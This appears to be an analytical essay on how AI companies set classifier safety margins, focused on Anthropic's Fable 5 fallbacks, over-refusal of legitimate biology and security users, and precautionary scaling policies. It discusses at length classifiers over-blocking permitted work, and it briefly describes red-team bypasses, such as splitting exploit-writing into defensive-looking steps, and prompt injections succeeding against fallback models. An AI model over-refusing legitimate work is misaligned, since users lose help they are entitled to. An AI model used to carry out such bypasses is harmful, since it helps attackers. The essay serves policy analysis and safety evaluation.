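Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months until the classifiers were better.

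The block was also broad because the classifiers couldn't easily distinguish good uses from bad ones. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous task as such work, and a classifier that can't distinguish the attacker's request from a real researcher's has to allow both or block both.

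### Where Anthropic draws the boundary

In Anthropic's diagrams, requests lie along a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, and the classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary. Anthropic places this boundary well to the left of the requests it is worried about, and the gap between them is the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

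For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published the four categories that the classifiers try to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
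| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; analyzing logs; fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Security professionals do many of the tasks in the second category every day. Anthropic defines false positives as blocks the classifier isn't supposed to make, so it doesn't count blocks on these tasks, which it means to block. But a tester who has a client's permission to break into a system is making a harmless request, so blocking it is an over-refusal in the ordinary sense. A company's reported false-positive rate can therefore be much lower than the rate at which it turns away harmless users. The company can also lower the reported rate by either lengthening or shortening its list of what to block.

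Like a safety factor, the margin can also limit the harm from jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak only slightly extends what the model will do, the requests it unblocks fall inside the margin and are probably harmless. Without a margin, the same jailbreak would unblock something dangerous.

### What a fallback costs

A fallback usually harms an innocent user less than a refusal does, because the user still gets an answer. OpenAI reduced the harm from false positives in another way, by training GPT-5 itself to give the safe part of an answer. When false positives do less harm, a lower threshold is justified. At a penalty weight of 999, for example, the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.02% if a fallback is only a fifth as bad as a refusal.

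However, the weaker model may also help an attacker. If its answer did half as much damage as the stronger model's, the fallback would prevent only half the damage, and the threshold would rise to 0.04%. So a fallback works best when the weaker model is nearly as good for ordinary purposes but much less useful for dangerous ones.

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much an innocent user loses when a request goes to a fallback model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, compares it with Opus 5, the current fallback for biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Opus 5 achieved about 86% of the newer model's score in coding and 55% in science. If completing the task is all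 that matters, a fallback is about 14% as bad as a refusal for coding and 45% as bad for science. Biologists, whose requests the classifiers block most broadly, probably lose more than programmers do.

Companies that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise a flagged prompt gets a refusal, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains. These arrangements also made it harder for independent evaluators to measure what Fable 5 could do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, but the switch was recorded in a separate log. An evaluator who didn't search the log could attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

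Falling back to an older model is a precaution against misuse by the user, but it can also make the user more vulnerable to attacks by others. Older models tend to be easier to trick with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that the AI reads. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against the fallback model.

### Nineteen days offline

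On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately but couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin.

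If that is right, blocking the technique prevented almost no harm, because attackers could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

The stricter classifier is easier to justify as a condition of getting the model back. If it interrupted an extra 1% of a daily user's sessions, those interruptions would take more than five years to add up to the 19 days the user had just lost, and in both cases the user could still turn to Opus. A programmer whose debugging sessions fell back to Opus every day would disagree, but for users as a whole, another suspension was the bigger danger after June 12.

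A single jailbreak, even a minor one, can lead a government to shut down a model, while thousands of false positives lead mainly to complaints. This gives the developer a reason to set a wider safety margin than the risk of misuse alone would justify. Anthropic responded partly by proposing a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. A government could then respond less severely to a jailbreak that only gets the model to answer requests blocked as a precaution than to one that helps with real attacks.

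### Relaxing the biology rules

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the list of rules from which it learns what to block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It then asked internal and external experts for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could help people understand their symptoms or lab results, and support doctors and nurses with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so professional biologists couldn't yet rely on it.

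Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is probably true, but a fall in false positives doesn't prove it, since a higher threshold would also have reduced them. If the original classifier blocked 80% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of harmful ones, an 85% cut in false positives would mean that it now blocked 12% of the harmless requests. If a higher threshold accounted for the whole cut, the classifier would now catch only 86% of harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it didn't publish the rates before and after.

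In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in biology fallbacks across its products. In September, it described the same figure as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under either description, a student would notice a large improvement, while a virologist might notice none.

### A wider margin with fewer false positives

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic's safety report on the model, *System Card* (2026), states that the classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

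Anthropic achieved this partly by changing what it blocks. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The classifiers still block searching compiled programs for flaws, which attackers are more likely to need to do. The classifiers also became less likely to interrupt defensive work such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in, though they still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

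The September evidence is more complete than the August evidence because it covers both kinds of error. The classifiers flagged all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test, and Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5. Together with the lower false-positive rate, these results suggest that the classifiers got better at telling harmful content from harmless content. However, a perfect score can't show whether a wider margin added any protection, and the test examples came from Anthropic's own categories.

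The size of the improvement is hard to determine. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but also about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, and interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. If the old safeguards made 80 mistaken blocks and 20 correct ones, and the new safeguards make 20 of each, interventions have fallen by 60% but false positives have fallen by 75%. For both to have fallen by 60%, either correct blocks must also have fallen by 60% or almost all the interventions must have been mistakes. Fewer correct blocks wouldn't necessarily mean less safety, since Anthropic now allows some requests that it used to block on purpose.

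Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits. In ten sessions, they split the job into parts that looked defensive or educational, such as repairing a flaw and writing a test for the repair. Four of those sessions led to an exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic could widen the safety margin to block these parts too, but that would also block requests that ordinary programmers make all the time.

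### Where the margin stands now

Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic announced it on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Anthropic's help page for all three Fable models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users should still expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, although the models can help with routine tasks. A large fraction of dual-use biology questions also fall back.

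A third restriction, originally hidden, covers some work on building advanced AI models, such as designing specialized chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests and that "these safeguards will not be visible". The help page now lists these requests among the visible fallbacks. This helps users the classifier flags by mistake, because a notice lets them rephrase the question or go elsewhere, whereas they may have believed a deliberately worse answer.

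A fallback is more disruptive than a single weaker answer. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the model may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation.

Anthropic has also been slow to update its fallback models. It sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although the newer Opus 5.5 is available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, twice what Opus 5 scored in September. A scientist who expects a block may therefore do better by choosing Opus 5.5 from the start, though it also has safeguards.

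The same page gives a rough measure of how much Fable 5.2's safeguards reduce its performance on scientific tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a 0.7-point gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. In September, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the coding benchmark was 5.1 points. Because the benchmarks differ, this doesn't show that the margin has shrunk. The newer result does suggest that the loss in performance can be small across a broad mixture of tasks, even if it is large for a virologist.

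### What the published rates leave out

The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure puts an upper limit on the total disruption but doesn't measure the false-positive rate.

The overall fallback rate is also an average over very different users. If 4% of sessions are about biology or security, and all of those fall back while no others do, the average is 4%, the same as if every user were interrupted once in 25 sessions. But in the first case, specialists never get the new model for their work, and everyone else can ignore the problem. Fallback rates by profession or subject would distinguish these cases. Anthropic could estimate them from its own traffic, which it keeps for 30 days by default, partly to find and reduce false positives.

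The over-refusal rates in Anthropic's system card are much lower, because the company measured them without the production classifiers. It tested models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages, and on harmful requests about the same subjects. Anthropic ran each model once without a system prompt and once with the system prompt used on Claude.ai, its chatbot website. The last column assumes that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

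| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with instructions | Break-even weight of the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% → 0.34% | 94.67% → 99.53% | 70 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% → 0.47% | 96.34% → 98.54% | 170 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% → 0.59% | 96.94% → 99.54% | 220 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% → 1.54% | 96.67% → 99.20% | 380 |

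The instructions look worthwhile for Fable 5.1 if a harmful answer is more than about 70 times as bad as an over-refusal. The true threshold is probably higher, because Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included some practical detail.

Fable 5 itself may well refuse harmless requests as rarely as this table indicates, but its users deal with the model and the classifiers together. In June, a biologist could have had every question about proteins redirected, even though the system's published over-refusal rate was 0.59%.

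None of Anthropic's announcements estimates how much harm the margin prevents, but a break-even calculation shows how little it would have to prevent. Suppose a million sessions produce 50,000 fallbacks, all of them mistaken, and each costs the user $2, for a total of $100,000. The earlier bioterrorism estimate implies that an epidemic costs about $12 trillion, so the margin breaks even if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by 1 in 120 million for every million sessions. Nobody can measure a change that small, so almost any margin can look reasonable by this calculation. The calculation is more useful for comparing margins. If a narrower margin would catch nearly all the same attackers, most of the $100,000 buys almost no extra protection.

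### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's longer-term answer for specialists is trusted access, in which it vets an organization and then removes some of the safeguards. Vetting helps distinguish harmful from legitimate requests by adding information that the requests don't contain. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who send a certain virology question mean harm, and that the penalty weight is 9,999, which means the classifier should block a question if the chance of harmful intent is above 0.01%. The classifier should block this question. If vetting reduces the share to 1 in 100,000 among approved users, the model should answer those users, even though the question and the weight are the same.

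Access has widened slowly. At the June launch, Anthropic promised a program for a small number of biologists. By September it had partnered with the US government to enroll the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, but only some US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Security teams could get Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards through a separate Cyber Verification Program. Since November, vetted organizations in both fields have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2.

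Vetted-access programs are least helpful to the people who are hardest to vet, such as students, independent researchers and staff at small foreign laboratories. These users still have to use the public model, with its wide safety margin. Approved accounts also become more valuable to steal, so a developer can't treat the probability of harm as zero after vetting.

### Launching strict and relaxing later

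In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the launch by arguing that the practical alternative was for users to be sent back to Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%. This is a strong argument against delay, because most users gained a better model, and a biologist whose every question fell back to Opus was hardly worse off than before the launch.

The argument is weaker for the particular margin Anthropic chose, because the company could also have launched with a narrower one. By August, it could let Fable 5 explain a blood test without, as far as it could tell, giving up protection against weapons work. If it could have drawn that boundary in June, two months of fallbacks on medical questions added very little safety. Anthropic says it needed the time to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier, and it had already doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch.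 That is plausible, though only the company knows how much of the work it could have done earlier.

Anthropic also bears only part of the burden of its caution. It can lose customers, and in September it acknowledged complaints about the safeguards, but a user whose request is wrongly blocked loses time and sometimes pays for the mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model answers, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked request with 100,000 tokens of new text costs the user $0.80, and the answer from Opus costs extra. Anthropic limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which don't include cybersecurity.

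This doesn't show that the margin is too wide, because most of the harm from a misused model would also fall on others, such as the victims of an epidemic or an attack on a hospital. A company that considered only its own revenue could easily be too lax. The export controls made a lapse immediately expensive for Anthropic, but they followed a bypass that, according to the company, gave attackers nothing new.

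Monitoring conversations after the fact can replace some of the safety margin. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, there would be about 13 false alarms for each correct flag. That would be terrible for a rule that blocks users, but here a false alarm only leads to some review.

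The method has been in use since June and has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, and a policy of relaxing safety margins later needs this kind of evidence. But because the review happens after the response, it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. It is therefore a better substitute for a wide margin when harm requires many conversations, as in a long hacking campaign, than when one answer could be enough.

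How much harm the margin prevents also depends on what blocked users do next. Biologists and attackers can both switch to a less restricted model. In RefusalBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far fewer of the benign protein-design prompts than Claude Opus 4.7 did. If both switch easily, Anthropic loses some customers and the margin prevents little harm. Anthropic argues for the margin on the grounds that Fable 5 could give attackers help they couldn't find anywhere else.

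That advantage can disappear quickly. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, far ahead of the 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. A general science benchmark doesn't measure the ability to make weapons, and the rival models have safeguards too. But Anthropic also judges jailbreaks by whether other tools offer the same capability. It treats a bypass that reveals the Log4Shell flaw as serious in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could find the flaw, and as harmless today, when every scanner detects it. A margin that was right for Fable 5 in June could be too wide for the same model by December, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

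## Caution in AI company policies and European rules

A safety classifier applies caution to one request at a time. The leading AI companies also have written policies on when a whole model needs such safeguards. These policies set capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger protection, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Tests often can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company also needs a rule for what to do while this is uncertain.

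### Safeguards before proof

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy placed the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. A model needed the next level of protection if it reached a threshold or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that it was far enough below one.

That May, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 did. It activated them anyway. The protections included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model.

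Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the protections for models more capable than Sonnet 3.7. Launching early let it refine them before they were needed. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model they covered did not need them. The protections instead became a baseline, which Anthropic promises to maintain or improve in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July.

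OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" of this but was taking a precautionary approach. ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with that classification, according to Fortune (2025).

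ChatGPT agent had scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The new classification therefore probably reflected the agent's extra tools, or OpenAI's lower tolerance for doubt, more than a jump in measured ability. OpenAI then applied the same precaution to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, praised the ChatGPT agent decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

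Both decisions apply the threshold rule for single requests to a whole model. A company that activates safeguards at a 5% chance that the model is dangerous is acting as if failing to activate them for a dangerous model is at least 19 times as bad as activating them needlessly. Neither company gave a probability when it explained its decision. Anthropic's classifiers blocked few queries (a later version refused only about 1 in 2,000), so even a small chance of danger could justify them. Only a larger chance could justify blocking almost all of biology, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 a year later.

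The safeguards of 2025 may have been unnecessary. In a laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 helped much less than forecasters had expected. But nobody had that result when the companies decided to use the safeguards, and Anthropic gained practice with classifiers that it later needed.

### Acting on expected acceleration

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" capabilities improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, if "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year.

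Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't. The policy has no margin around the factor of 2. If Anthropic had allowed for a 10% error, it would have treated anything above 1.8 as a crossing.

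On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

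Counting expected acceleration gives Anthropic extra time as a safety margin. If it takes six months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, a year's worth of ordinary progress has already happened. Anthropic had reason to worry about this delay, because it acknowledged on November 2 that it had not identified an earlier significant acceleration until after it occurred.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic acted cautiously on weak evidence or kept strong evidence private, which makes this a less clear case of precaution than the two from 2025.

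Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and published risk reports with outside review. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends partly on whether developers hold back a model when something looks wrong.

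### A required margin with no required size

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly calls for a safety margin. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

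Under the chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that takes into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment;
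- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that don't bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record of similar assessments;
- safeguards that might fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code doesn't prescribe a size. A developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it has to report the details of its margins to the EU's AI Office.

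METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might write such a tier. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. (METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this definition.)

Suppose one developer allows a factor of 2 for improvement before its next assessment and a factor of 1.5 for ability that its tests missed. The combined factor is 3, so it applies the tier's protections once a model can solve challenges that take about 2.7 hours. Another developer allows a factor of 1.1 for each and waits until a model can solve challenges that take about 6.6 hours. Both could describe their margins as appropriate.

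These allowances resemble the partial factors in structural codes, except that the Eurocodes specify the numbers, so two engineers who follow them should design similar beams. The Eurocodes can do this because they draw on measurements of steel strength and snow loads, and on a long record of buildings that stayed up. The AI code had no comparable data behind it, so any numbers in it would have been guesses.

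Even a guessed safety margin might have been useful. The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 has no single origin, but engineers all know it, so they can debate it and test designs against it. The AI Office could move toward a shared margin by comparing those that developers report and eventually setting a minimum.

A developer could also use the errors in its past assessments to choose a margin. If it has made 19 assessments, then under the conformal rule used in robust optimization, a margin as large as the largest error should cover the next error with at least 95% probability. This works only if the next assessment resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the pace of progress may just have doubled.

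### Starting from acceptable risk

Capability thresholds don't specify how much risk a company is accepting. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed deciding that first. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the probability of an attack that causes a given amount of damage. Companies would use it to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

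Suppose a regulator accepts at most 100 expected deaths a year from a model's help with biological attacks. If an epidemic would kill 1.4 million people, as the earlier bioterrorism estimate implies, the model can be allowed to raise the annual chance of one by at most about 1 in 14,000. If an epidemic would kill 100,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is 14 times as high. Someone then has to judge what test result corresponds to either limit.

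The main objection to such risk estimates is that they are too unreliable to base decisions on. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, so they recommend that companies decide by capabilities for now. But a company that sets only a capability threshold still accepts some level of risk, and unless it states that level as a number, nobody can object that 100 deaths, for example, is too many. A rough risk threshold therefore seems useful for exposing disagreements, even if it is too imprecise to decide close cases.

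The EU's Code, which Anderljung helped draft as a working group vice-chair, includes only part of the idea. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may use words such as "unlikely" and "high". They must define their tiers by capabilities and may also use risk estimates in the definitions.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed criteria. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at future levels of capability, because it found lists of required controls too rigid. It concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

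Forecasting researchers have begun to estimate the missing link between capabilities and risk. In a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much certain model capabilities would raise the annual risk of an epidemic. A regulator could compare their answers directly with a risk threshold. But most forecasters barely changed such estimates after the laboratory trial, so it is unclear what evidence would correct a wrong one.

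### Nine versions of one policy

Critics of company frameworks argue that a developer who chooses its own safety margin will shrink it when competitors catch up. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its policy, so readers can check this for one company. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

| Date | Change | Effect on caution |
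| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Replaced a 6× buffer in its testing rules with informal estimates | Looser |
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Looser |
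| February 2026 | Made the commitment to delay unsafe models depend on competitors, but added regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Specified that the AI research threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be | Looser |

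The 6× buffer was the closest thing to an engineering safety factor. Measured in effective compute, it equals about ten months of progress at the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, or five months if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be. That is probably true, but such uncertainty is a reason to have a buffer. A better argument for the change is that a fixed number can become outdated as testing methods improve. The current policy has no numerical margin.

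*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement of the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 to May 22, eight days after the May 2025 change took effect. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic relaxing a standard it was about to have to meet, and we can't tell from the published explanation which was the reason.

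Anthropic cited competition as a reason for the largest change to its policy. The first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures.

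The argument has the same structure as the case against closing nuclear reactors when coal will replace them. But every developer can make it about the others, and all may then proceed at a risk that none would have accepted alone. Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its commitment in anticipation of the pressure. As a partial check, its board and the trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

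The critics are therefore right about Anthropic's advance commitments, but in practice the company has still acted cautiously. It activated ASL-3 without proof that Opus 4 needed it, launched Fable 5 with its widest classifier margin so far and paused new releases in November. It also declared the AI research threshold met four months after narrowing it, which suggests it was not trying to avoid the threshold. But a company can easily withdraw precautions it takes at its own discretion, and the policy now contains less that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

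Competition has also lowered safety margins in engineering, as with American boilers. There, however, code committees changed the safety factor for the whole industry and had long service records to consult. Anthropic's record also may not be typical of AI developers. The EU's Code requires developers to record how and why they change their frameworks and to give the AI Office unredacted copies, so the office should be able to check whether other companies' margins have shrunk.
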